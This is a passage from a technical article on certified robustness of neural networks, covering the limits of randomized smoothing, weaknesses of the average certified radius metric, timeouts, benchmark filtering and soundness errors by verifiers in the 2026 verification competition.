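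Even a unanimous vote supports only a lower bound of 0.99993 on p, for which Φ⁻¹ is about 3.8. With these settings, no certificate can exceed 3.8σ, which is 1.9 when σ is 0.5. This limit is visible in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, where certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 is 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ.

Adding noise is a much easier way to get a larger radius, but it hides the content of the image. In the same experiments, clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. The loss can also differ greatly between classes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy separately for each CIFAR-10 class. At σ = 0.12, the classifier recognised 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles. At σ = 1, it recognised 22% of cats and 68% of ships. The average radius on correctly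 classified images was about three times as large at σ = 1, so someone who looked only at those radii would have seen a clear improvement.

### The error budget

An error level of 0.1% allows about ten false certificates in 10,000, and nothing in the output identifies which ones are false. The actual number is probably lower. A certificate based on an overestimate of p can still be true, because real classifiers are rarely as fragile as the worst case in the proof.

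Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects a certified accuracy for these errors. They reported 49% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, using 500 test images. By their formula, the true figure for those 500 images is at least 48%, with 99.9% confidence. The choice of images is a larger source of uncertainty, since a different random 500 could easily move the result by four points in either direction.

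The 0.1% limit on the chance of a false certificate holds for one certification run per image. If someone ran the procedure 100 times with fresh noise and kept the largest radius, the chance could rise to nearly 10%. A published radius should therefore come with the number of runs as well as the number of samples.

Researchers have also made mistakes with the error budget. Some methods get larger radii by bounding the runner-up's probability separately instead of assuming that it gets all the remaining votes. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the error budget must then cover every class, because the same random votes also determine which class comes second. If a budget of 0.001 is split equally among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each gets one in a million. They found that earlier methods had allocated the budget wrongly,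 and they give a counterexample in which dividing it by two is not enough. Their method groups unlikely classes so that the budget is split into fewer parts.

Other methods adapt the noise to each image, using more where the classifier is confident, but the proof above assumes the same σ at the original image and the attacked one. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed that certificates from earlier such methods lacked formal guarantees. They also calculated that, for an ImageNet-sized image with p = 0.999, no certificate is possible if the noise level at the attacked image is below 99.4% of the level at the original. For an MNIST digit, the threshold is 90.8%.

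### Which classifier has the guarantee

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still change its output after a tiny change to the input, so a company that certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base one has no certificate for its product.

Deploying the smoothed version takes a lot of computing time. On the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used in 2019, one ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds, so 10,000 certificates would have taken almost 13 days. An answer without a certificate needs fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the test images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

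The theorem describes an ideal classifier that counts infinitely many votes, but a deployed one counts a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this difference by staying inside the certified radius and pushing the winning answer's share of the votes down to just over half. The ideal classifier would still give the same answer, but the deployed one would often abstain. If abstaining is harmful, for instance because a vehicle then stops in traffic, the certificate doesn't rule out a successful attack.

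### Smoothing in high dimensions

The formula for the radius doesn't contain d, the number of values in the image. As the conversions above show, an L2 radius of 1 is a weaker guarantee on a larger image, but Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images also tolerate more noise. A 224 by 224 photograph has 16 pixels for each pixel of a 56 by 56 version. Averaging each block of 16 cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger image can tolerate four times the noise and have four times the radius. The square root of d is also four times as large, so a change spread evenly over the image can still alter each value by the same amount.

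In high dimensions, the noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) notes that the noise's total L2 length is close to σ√d, while the radius is at most about 4σ. For the 224 by 224 photograph with σ = 0.5, certifying changes of at most 1.9 requires the base classifier to recognise images that noise has moved by about 194.

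The L2 radius shrinks as d grows only if the total length of the noise is held down. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the radius that contains the factor 5/√d, and concludes that the radius diminishes as d grows. But the limit also contains a second factor, which for bell-curve noise grows roughly as σ√d, so the √d terms cancel and the limit is about 5σ.

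In the L-infinity norm, the certified radius does shrink as the input dimension d grows. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) converts an L2 certificate into an L-infinity certificate by dividing its radius by √d. Even with a unanimous vote at σ = 1, a 224 by 224 photograph gets an L-infinity radius of about 2.5 levels. To certify 8 levels, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

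They also proved that changing the shape of the noise cannot remove this dependence on d, as long as the noise is independent for each value. A base classifier that uses only the sum of all the values shows why. The noise in that sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, and an attacker who raises every value by ε raises the sum by εd. When ε is σ/√d, the attacker shifts the sum by one standard deviation, which is enough to move the votes substantially. Yang and colleagues proved a more general limit for any method that uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise, even if the noise differs between inputs.

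*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) reviews possible remedies, including methods that first reduce the number of dimensions and one called double sampling. On small images, verifiers that compute bounds through the network already do better for the L-infinity norm. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network with 35% certified accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Smoothing would need an L2 radius of 1.74 to cover the same changes, and Cohen and colleagues' best 2019 model had 14% certified accuracy at the smaller radius of 1.5.

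### Changes that people care about

Many harmless changes to a photograph lie far outside these balls. Raising every value by 0.05, a slight brightening, moves a 224 by 224 image by 19 in L2. If the left half of the image is black and the right half is white, moving the edge by one pixel flips 672 values from one extreme to the other, for an L2 distance of 26 and the largest possible L-infinity distance. Fog, rain or a small rotation usually changes far more of the image than this one-pixel shift does.

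The classifier may well give the right answer on such images, but the certificate doesn't prove it. Certificates are often conservative. Cohen and colleagues constructed a smoothed classifier whose answer doesn't change at any distance, yet whose certified radius can be made arbitrarily small. Delattre and colleagues report that a gap between proven and measured robustness persists in practice.

One way to get a more relevant input set is to start from the physical change. The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns an indoor robot's camera. Its proposers used a dense three-dimensional scan of the room to compute how the picture changes as the camera moves, and recorded the lowest and highest value each pixel takes. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every combination of pixel values within those ranges, including combinations no camera would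 produce.

The camera movements are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give the examples of a shift of 0.00001 metres, about a tenth of the thickness of a sheet of paper, and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, which moves the view of a wall ten metres away by about 0.04 millimetres. If each proof covers 0.00001 metres in either direction, it would take 500 of them, end to end, to cover one centimetre of travel, yet any one of them could accurately be described as "verified against camera motion".

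The H²V method from the previous section searches over the angle, scale and shift directly, so its ranges can be much wider. For changes without a simple formula, another competition benchmark uses a generative model, a network trained to produce altered images. The model takes a handwritten digit and a short list of numbers that describes a slanting distortion. The verifier then checks the classifier on every image the model can produce from lists within a small distance of a chosen one. The guarantee is relevant to real slanted handwriting only to the extent that the model imitates it well.

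A ball can also contain images on which a changed answer is reasonable. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), visually checked counterexamples from α,β-CROWN, such as an untidy 0 that also resembles a 6. They judged the changed answer acceptable on 79 of 695 counterexamples for an MNIST network, or about 11% (their summary gives 12.9%), and on 35 of 615 for a CIFAR-10 network, or about 6%. A network that fails the robustness test on such images may be behaving sensibly, so a larger certified radius isn't necessarily an improvement.

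### Boxes around sentences

A sentence changes by whole characters or words, so text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. Researchers therefore measure distance between embeddings. In the GPT-2 proofs, the ball around a sentence's embedding contained no other text's embedding.

The safeNLP benchmark draws its regions around real rewordings instead. Its two tasks are recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is a machine and recognising certain medical queries. For each relevant sentence, the proposers generated variants by changing characters and words and by having a language model, Vicuna, rephrase the whole sentence. Another model, Sentence-BERT, produced the embeddings, and the benchmark represents each variant by 30 numbers. The input set is the smallest box that contains all the variants of one sentence, with a lower and upper limit for each number. The verifier must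 prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

The box contains every variant used to draw it, so the proof covers some real sentences. A new rewording may fall outside. Suppose the proposers drew a box around 39 variants, and someone then generates a fortieth in the same way. On any one of the 30 numbers, the fortieth has a 95% chance of landing between the lowest and highest of the other 39. If the 30 numbers were independent, it would land inside the whole box only 21% of the time. The numbers in a real embedding are not independent, so the true share could be considerably higher, but the proof does not establish what it is.

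The box also covers too much. It has about a billion corners, and most of its points probably match no sentence. It could contain a sentence with a different meaning, in which case a successful proof would guarantee a wrong answer for that sentence.

The verified network has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proof does not cover Sentence-BERT. Generating milder variants could also raise the count of verified boxes, because milder variants produce smaller boxes, which are easier to verify. Anyone using the result as evidence about a chatbot's filter should measure how many rewordings by real users fall inside the boxes.

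### What small balls are good for

Cohen and colleagues note that many proposed defences withstood the attacks known at the time, but stronger attacks later broke most of them. If a certificate is correct, no attack within its radius can change the model's prediction, however small that radius is.

A certified radius is most useful when something other than the classifier limits the size of the change. For example, when software processes a photograph and rounds each value to a whole level, it moves each value by at most half a level, so a 224 by 224 image moves by at most 0.76 in L2. A certified radius of 1 guarantees that this rounding will not change the answer, but a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, is too small to guarantee it.

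Deliberate attacks can also fit the pattern. Someone who tampers with a medical scan between the scanner and the classifier can set every value exactly, but may need to keep the changes too small for a radiologist to notice. In that case, the radius needs to match what people can see. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by a single level is practically invisible but has an L2 length of 1.5, so an L2 certificate with radius 1 would not cover it, while an L-infinity certificate with radius 1/255 would.

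An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign doesn't need to hide it. If the sticker covers 20 by 20 pixels of the camera's image and changes each color value by half its range, the L2 distance is about 17. Showing that a system is protected against that attack would require verifying a property about stickers, with stated limits on their size and position.

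## How average radius and certified accuracy can be raised

A certification run gives one radius per test image, often thousands in all, so researchers usually compare models by a single summary figure. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean radius over the test set, with wrongly classified images counted as zero. Certified accuracy, the measure used in the LipNeXt comparisons, is the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified at one chosen radius.

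Average certified radius (ACR) is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so very different models can have similar averages. A model with radii of 3, 0, 0 and 0 on four images has an ACR of 0.75, although it may be wrong about three of them. A model with a radius of 0.7 on all four images has a lower ACR.

### A classifier with one fixed answer

Sun and colleagues, who want researchers to stop using ACR for randomized smoothing, start with a classifier that gives the same answer for every image. Noise never changes that answer, so every vote is unanimous and only the number of noisy copies limits the radius. If all N votes agree and the allowed error is α, the lower bound on the winning probability is α^(1/N). With K equally common classes, the fixed answer is right for one image in K, which gives

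> ACR = (σ / K) × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹ of it grows without limit, so the constant classifier can reach any ACR at all.

The toy case has two equally common classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The rival classifier correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every image, so after smoothing it classifies every image correctly. With 50 copies per image, the constant classifier's lower bound is 0.001^(1/50), or 0.871, and Φ⁻¹(0.871) is 1.13. Half the images get that radius and the other half get zero, so the ACR is 0.565. On a typical image, the rival classifies 45 of the 50 copies correctly, which gives a lower bound of only 0.707 and a radius of 0.544.

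| Noisy copies per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, classifier with p = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking flips twice even though neither classifier changes. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead because its rival's radius can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), which is 1.28. With the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier, which is wrong half the time, would score about 1.91 and its rival about 1.26.

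With more classes, extra copies raise the constant classifier's ACR very slowly. For ten classes and σ = 1, reaching an ACR of 1 would take about 10²⁴ copies per image. Raising σ increases ACR much faster, because noise never changes a constant classifier's output. At σ = 2.5 and 100,000 copies, a constant classifier would have an ACR of 0.95 on CIFAR-10, higher than any result for that dataset in Sun and colleagues' tables, with a clean accuracy of 10%. This is unlikely to mislead anyone, because researchers normally compare models at the same σ and also publish clean accuracy. The same weakness is more harmful when it affects comparisons between serious models.

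### Why easy images dominate the average

Here p is the probability that the base classifier gives the correct answer on a noisy copy. The radius, σ × Φ⁻¹(p), rises slowly for middling values of p and very steeply near 1. With σ = 1 and 100,000 copies, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image increases the radius from about 2.3 to 3.0. Raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image adds the same 0.7, but it takes 760 more correct answers per thousand noisy copies instead of nine. Raising p from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing, because the smoothed classifier still gets the image wrong.

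Sun and colleagues caution that a larger reward for progress on easy images doesn't make that progress easier to achieve, so they checked what existing training methods do. The simplest, Gaussian training, trains the base classifier on images with random noise added. More elaborate methods have since raised ACR considerably, and the best of those they compared on CIFAR-10 was CAT-RS, from 2023. The table shows certified accuracy at σ = 0.5, and its last row is a method that Sun and colleagues built to exploit ACR.

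| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

CAT-RS has a 35% higher ACR than Gaussian training, but the share of images it classifies correctly is 6.4 percentage points lower. Its gains at radius 1 and beyond are large, but someone who needs protection only against changes of 0.25 would be slightly better off with Gaussian training, the oldest method. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that could have a high ACR while never learning certain difficult faces.

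They also measured how much each kind of image influenced the network's weights during training. Under Gaussian training, an easy image (p above 0.5) had 0.45 times as much influence as a hard one. Under CAT-RS, it had 4.28 times as much.

### A record ACR from a reduced training set

If ACR mostly rewards work on easy images, then a crude method that concentrates on them should match years of research. Sun and colleagues made three changes to Gaussian training:

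1. Partway through training, they discarded every training image whose p was below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ. On CIFAR-10 this left 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.
2. They showed the network the remaining images more often the larger their certified radius was.
3. They replaced much of the random noise with noise of the same overall size that made the classifier fail. Without this step, an image with p near 1 gives the network almost nothing to learn from.

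Evaluation used the full test set. The resulting average certified radii (ACRs) on CIFAR-10 were 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. Clean accuracy was 4.7 to 9.5 points lower than with Gaussian training. On ImageNet, a version without the second step achieved 95%, 96% and 85% of the best method's ACR gain over Gaussian training.

Over three repeated runs, the mean ACR at σ = 0.25 was 0.561, slightly below CAT-RS, so the new method ties with the old record at that noise level. Its lead is wide only at σ = 1. Discarding images is less harmful than it sounds. At σ = 0.5, discarding without the other two steps raised certified accuracy at every radius and raised clean accuracy from 65.7% in that experiment's baseline run to 68.4%. Most of the loss in clean accuracy came from the failure-seeking noise, especially in combination with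 the reweighting. At σ = 1, however, discarding alone lowered clean accuracy by almost five points.

The experiment shows that a model can set a new record ACR while recognising fewer images than the simplest baseline. It doesn't show that the field has made no progress, and Sun and colleagues say that certified accuracy at large radii has improved over the years.

### How much rested on ACR, and what could replace it

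To find out how much average certified radius (ACR) matters, Sun and colleagues surveyed papers from four leading machine learning conferences between 2020 and 2024. They kept 13 that proposed general methods and used the standard certification procedure. Ten of these adapted the model and claimed state-of-the-art results. Eight of the ten reported ACR, and seven based their claim on it even though they did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

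ACR ranks two models correctly when one model's curve lies above the other's at every radius, because the better model then has the larger area under its curve. It misleads when the curves cross, as they do in the table above. Sun and colleagues propose two replacements, one for when the number of noisy copies and the allowed error are fixed and one for when they are not.

If the noise levels are fixed, researchers should report the best certified accuracy at each radius across all of them. This is a fair way to compare training methods, but it can make a product look better than it is. For the easy-image method, the best figures are 76.6% at radius 0, 38.9% at radius 1 and 20.6% at radius 2, and they come from three different models. The model that reaches 20.6% at radius 2 has a clean accuracy of only 42.0%. A company that deploys one model should publish that model's certified accuracy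 at each radius.

If the number of copies varies, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test set, estimated with about 100,000 copies per image. Anyone can then calculate the certified accuracy for a setting with fewer copies without running the model again. For example, their σ = 1 model has 36.5% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 in the standard setting. If a small device could run only 100 copies, with an allowed error of 1%, an image would need a p of at least 0.81 to be certified at that radius. In the test set, 31.6% of images have a p that high, so that is the expected certified accuracy.

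Comparing models by their distributions of p doesn't always produce a winner. Model A beats model B only if A has the larger share of images above every value of p from 0.5 upwards. At σ = 0.5, the model with the record average certified radius (ACR) has the smallest share of the models compared for values of p below 0.75. Gaussian training gives the largest share from 0.5 to about 0.65.

No one seems to have published a direct rebuttal, but the practice has continued. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) still lists state-of-the-art certified accuracy and average certified radius (ACR) among its contributions. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses ACR to measure the loss across a whole dataset when the number of noisy copies falls. That use is easier to defend because the classifier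 stays the same.

Sun, Mao and Vechev, three of the four critics, followed their own advice in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025). They let the noise level vary between images, which normally breaks the proof. They restore the proof by using a second smoothed model to pick the noise level and certify that the choice stays the same throughout the neighbourhood. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. A single system can then do well at both small and large radii, though it needs about 60% more computation. They report ImageNet gains separately for each radius, with 8.6% at 0.5, 17.1% at 1 and 9.1% at 1.5. They describe the CIFAR-10 gains as relative improvements. If the ImageNet gains are also relative, a 17.1% gain on a certified accuracy of 40% would be just under seven percentage points.

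### Unproved images and time limits

Certified accuracy avoids the worst problem of ACR, because each image counts once, however large its radius. But a constant classifier has a certified accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 at any radius, because it is right on 10% of the images and its prediction never changes. The Gaussian-trained model in the table scores below 10% at radius 1.5.

Timeouts are a larger difficulty, because certified accuracy counts only completed proofs and every timeout lowers it. Ladner and colleagues give unusually complete figures for six image classifiers in the 2026 verification competition. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained the classifiers with a method designed to make networks provably robust, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The radii are L-infinity distances, and the last column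 adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean | Certified | Timed out | True robust accuracy lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% and 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% and 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% and 36.83% |
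| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% and 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% and 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35% and 32.36% |

For the standard network at 2/255, the verifier proved robustness for 6,604 images and timed out on 658. The timed-out images were presumably all classified correctly, since a misclassified image needs no search. That leaves 1,092 correctly classified images for which the verifier found a change that makes the network misclassify them. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04%, if none of the timed-out images are robust, and 72.62%, if all of them are.

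At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but its range contains the standard network's whole range, so either network could be more robust. The verifier found slightly fewer breakable images for the wide network, 1,076 against 1,092. The certified figures do show that the wide network is harder to verify, which matters to anyone who needs the proof but doesn't mean the network is easier to attack.

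A longer time limit could raise the certified accuracy of either network without any change to its weights, but it would take a lot of computing time. At 1,000 seconds each, the 2,994 timeouts across the six networks already represent about 35 days of computing that produced no answer. Anyone who publishes a certified accuracy should therefore also report the time limit, the hardware and the share of images that timed out.

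Methods like LipNeXt's have no timeouts, and an image whose radius is too small is left unresolved. Without further evidence, the true robust accuracy of the two-billion-parameter model at radius 1 could be anywhere between its certified 22.4% and its clean 41.0%. Running strong attacks would lower the upper figure.

### The choice of radius

Certified accuracy in the table drops from 66.04% at 2/255 to 35.49% at 8/255 because the larger radius is harder to certify and because the network trained for it recognises far fewer unaltered images. A proof at 8/255 also covers every change within 2/255, so the network trained for 8/255 must have a certified accuracy of at least 35.49% at 2/255. That figure can't exceed the network's clean accuracy of 57.19%. The network trained for 2/255 is therefore better at the smaller radius, but its certified accuracy at 8/255 is unknown.

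Choosing the radius can also decide which model comes first. Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier networks on CIFAR-10 at three L2 radii. Four of the networks are shown here:

| Model | Clean | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| SLL | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
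| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |

Ranked by certified accuracy from best to worst, the order is LipNeXt, BRONet, SLL, AOL at a radius of 36/255, but AOL, SLL, LipNeXt, BRONet at 108/255. Someone promoting AOL could truthfully claim the highest certified accuracy of the four by quoting only the largest radius, while omitting a ten-point deficit in clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues report all three radii and point out the exception.

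The safest protection against this is to choose the radius before seeing any results, based on the changes the system will encounter in use. If nobody knows what those are, the whole curve is more informative than any single point on it.

### Which images count

Certified accuracy also depends on the set of images tested. The billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 30.0% at radius 1 on 400 ImageNet classes, while the same design reached 21.1% on all 1,000. Fewer classes leave fewer wrong answers to rule out, and clean accuracy was also higher on the subset, at 51.7% against 40.2%. Hu and colleagues used the subset to save computing time and labelled it clearly, but without the label, 30.0% would look like a large improvement.

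Researchers usually test on a sample because certifying a full test set takes too much computing time. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by randomized smoothing would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics card. A random sample is a reasonable alternative, provided that the researchers report its size and how they drew it.

Some measures deliberately leave out images. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports two measures for models that predict an angle. Absolute certified accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model both predicts correctly and certifies at the chosen radius. Conditional certified accuracy is the share of certified inputs that it predicts correctly. If a model certifies 400 of 1,000 inputs and is right on 380 of them, its absolute figure is 38% and its conditional figure is 95%. A model that certified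 only ten inputs, all correctly, would have a conditional figure of 100%. The paper includes the conditional figure because a user may want to know how far to trust a certificate once it has been issued. It counts a predicted angle as correct if it is within 10 degrees of the true one, and a looser tolerance would raise both figures. Confusingly, it abbreviates absolute certified accuracy as ACR.

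Benchmarks for verifiers go further and filter the test set by difficulty. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark, ViT, uses CIFAR-10 images. Its proposers removed the images on which a strong attack found a failure and those that a simple CROWN-style method could prove. They then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each of two networks. To see how such filtering changes a percentage, suppose a network classifies 600 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack breaks 150 of these, and a quick method proves 200 others. A slower verifier then proves 150 of the remaining 250 and times out on the other 100.

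| Images in the denominator | Proved | Percentage verified |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 test images | 350 | 35% |
| The 600 correctly classified | 350 | 58% |
| The 450 correctly classified and not broken by the attack | 350 | 78% |
| The 250 left after the ViT filter | 150 | 60% |

All four percentages describe the same network and the same proofs. Only the 35% is a certified accuracy, and the true robust accuracy is between 35% and 45%. Removing known failures raises the percentage and removing easy proofs lowers it, so a reader who knows only that someone filtered the set can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low.

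The filter makes sense for comparing verifiers, because problems that every tool or no tool can solve don't separate them. On the 200 ViT problems, the six tools that solved any proved between 10% and 100% of them, with α,β-CROWN at 61.5%. All six used the same networks and images, so the spread comes entirely from differences between the tools. Ladner and colleagues also warn that, with nearly all known failures removed, the benchmark may not expose a verifier that wrongly declares properties proved.

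The six networks in the timeout table show how much deliberate selection can matter. Across all 60,000 test images, α,β-CROWN reached a definite answer for 95% and timed out on the other 5%. For the competition, Kaulen picked ten images per network, including three that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. On these 60 problems, the same tool reached an answer for 63.3%, with an average time limit of at most six minutes.

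### "Solved" and "verified"

Competition tables count both proofs and counterexamples as solved. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 selected problems, 27 by proof and 11 by counterexample. Another tool, SuperSimple, solved 18.3% of the 60, all by counterexample.

For the traffic-sign networks, the best tool solved 36 of the 45 problems (80%), each by finding a counterexample. That is a success for the tool, but it means that at least 80% of the tested properties of the networks are false.

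The solved rate is even more flattering for the safeNLP problems, which use boxes around reworded sentences. Two tools solved all 1,080, meaning they reached a definite answer on each. The classifiers had the required property on 418 boxes, or 39%, and failed somewhere inside each of the other 662.

A perfect score can also reflect real proofs but rest on very few cases. On VGGNET16, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the benchmark, which would support the headline "100% verified" for a network with 138 million parameters.

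## When the verifier itself is wrong

The 18 proofs for VGGNET16 support the headline "100% verified" only if α,β-CROWN is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. The published method is sound in theory, but its implementation is a large program that can contain bugs and runs on hardware that rounds numbers.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Ladner and colleagues also publish a table of incorrect results or missing counterexamples, and eight of the 13 tools appear in it. Their results for each benchmark show where most of the errors occurred.

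| Tool | Place | Problems solved | Incorrect, or counterexample missing | Benchmark with the most errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 955 | safeNLP (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 94 | safeNLP (86) |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 58 | safeNLP (54) |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 10 | distribution shift (7) |
| SobolBox | 12 | 559 | 2 | cGAN (2) |
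| CORA | 6 | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

The error column combines two faults. One is a false proof, where the tool reports that a property holds although some input violates it. The other is where the tool reports a violation but supplies no input that passes the organisers' check. False proofs are far more dangerous because someone may rely on them.

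Agate's 955 errors are probably mostly of the second kind. Its developer describes it as an early implementation and says a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. The safeNLP results fit this explanation, since 662 of the properties are false and Agate received 661 penalties and no credit for any counterexample.

NeuralSAT's 94 errors are about 3.4% of its definite answers. Each error loses a tool 150 points, as many as 15 correct answers earn, but its score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT had 963 correct answers and 86 errors. The penalties for 65 errors were enough to cancel everything it earned there, so the other 21 did not lower its score. Without the safeNLP penalties, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

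Under this rule, guessing raises a tool's score on average if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. SobolBox works much like a tool that guesses well. It runs the network on many sample inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition nevertheless credits SobolBox with 204 proved properties, including all 59 true ones on a benchmark about aircraft taxiing. Other tools did prove those 59, but a reader who saw only SobolBox's count could not tell that it came from sampling.

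### Agreement without a known answer

The organisers usually don't know the correct answer to a problem in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input as a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, they penalise any tool that claimed a proof.

α,β-CROWN supplied counterexamples for 1,182 of the problems it solved, and anyone can check each one by running the network once. The other 1,982 results are claimed proofs that nobody checked. They earned points because no competitor produced a valid counterexample.

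On the ViT benchmark, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The proposers' filtering had left few counterexamples to find. No tool found any, and ACT received full credit. Its 77 additional proofs may all be correct, but the competition provides no evidence either way. On the distribution-shift benchmark, which has eight false properties, ACT received seven penalties.

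A false proof has gone unnoticed on the same benchmark before. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the rival α,β-CROWN team found a soundness problem in Marabou, which placed third. On the ViT networks, Marabou passed part of the work to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which could report that no counterexample existed when one was expected.

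Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence when they share components. At least four of the 2026 entrants used Gurobi for some problems. SuperSimple computes its bounds with a library written by the α,β-CROWN team, and Bright implements some of the same published methods. A fault in a shared component could make several tools wrong in the same way. Agreement between tools built on different principles is better evidence, but those tools could still all miss the same counterexample.

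Vibecheck came second with no recorded errors. The AI coding agent Claude Code wrote most of it over two months. The lack of recorded errors is encouraging, but it is based on the same incomplete check.

### Benchmarks with known answers

A more direct way to test a verifier is to give it problems whose answers are known. SoundnessBench contains 60 problems on two small networks, with deliberately planted counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding. SuperSimple, which relies on such an attack, found none of them, although α,β-CROWN produced valid counterexamples for 45 of the 60 properties. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a property is true.

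The SAT ReLU benchmark turns logic puzzles into networks. Take the formula "(a or b) and (not a or b)", where a and b are each 0 for false or 1 for true. One neuron per clause computes whether that clause fails:

> n₁ = ReLU(1 − a − b)
> n₂ = ReLU(a − b)
> y₁ = 1 − n₁ − n₂

If a and b are 0 or 1, y₁ equals 1 exactly when both clauses are true, for instance at a = 0, b = 1. A second output, y₂, sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over each variable x. For x between 0 and 1, this expression is zero at the endpoints and positive everywhere else, so requiring y₂ ≤ 0 forces every variable to be 0 or 1. The verifier must prove that no input gives both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, which is true exactly when the formula has no solution.

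The answer is known from how the formula is built. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) describe the method for a related set of problems in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. For a solvable formula, they pick a solution first and add only clauses that it satisfies. For an unsolvable one, they start with "a and not a" and repeatedly replace a clause C with the pair "C or x" and "C or not x". Each replacement makes the formula longer but keeps it unsolvable.

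The competition used 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable formulas. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, answered all 100 correctly. CORA made one error and SuperSimple made 14. On SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT made eight errors. α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one wrong one. The penalty for that error put it behind Vibecheck, which gave only 53 correct answers but made no errors.

Together, the two benchmarks make up less than 5% of the main track, but they account for every recorded error by α,β-CROWN, CORA and SuperSimple. Their problems may be unusually hard to handle numerically. Similar errors may also have gone unnoticed elsewhere because nobody knew the right answer. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth in future competitions.

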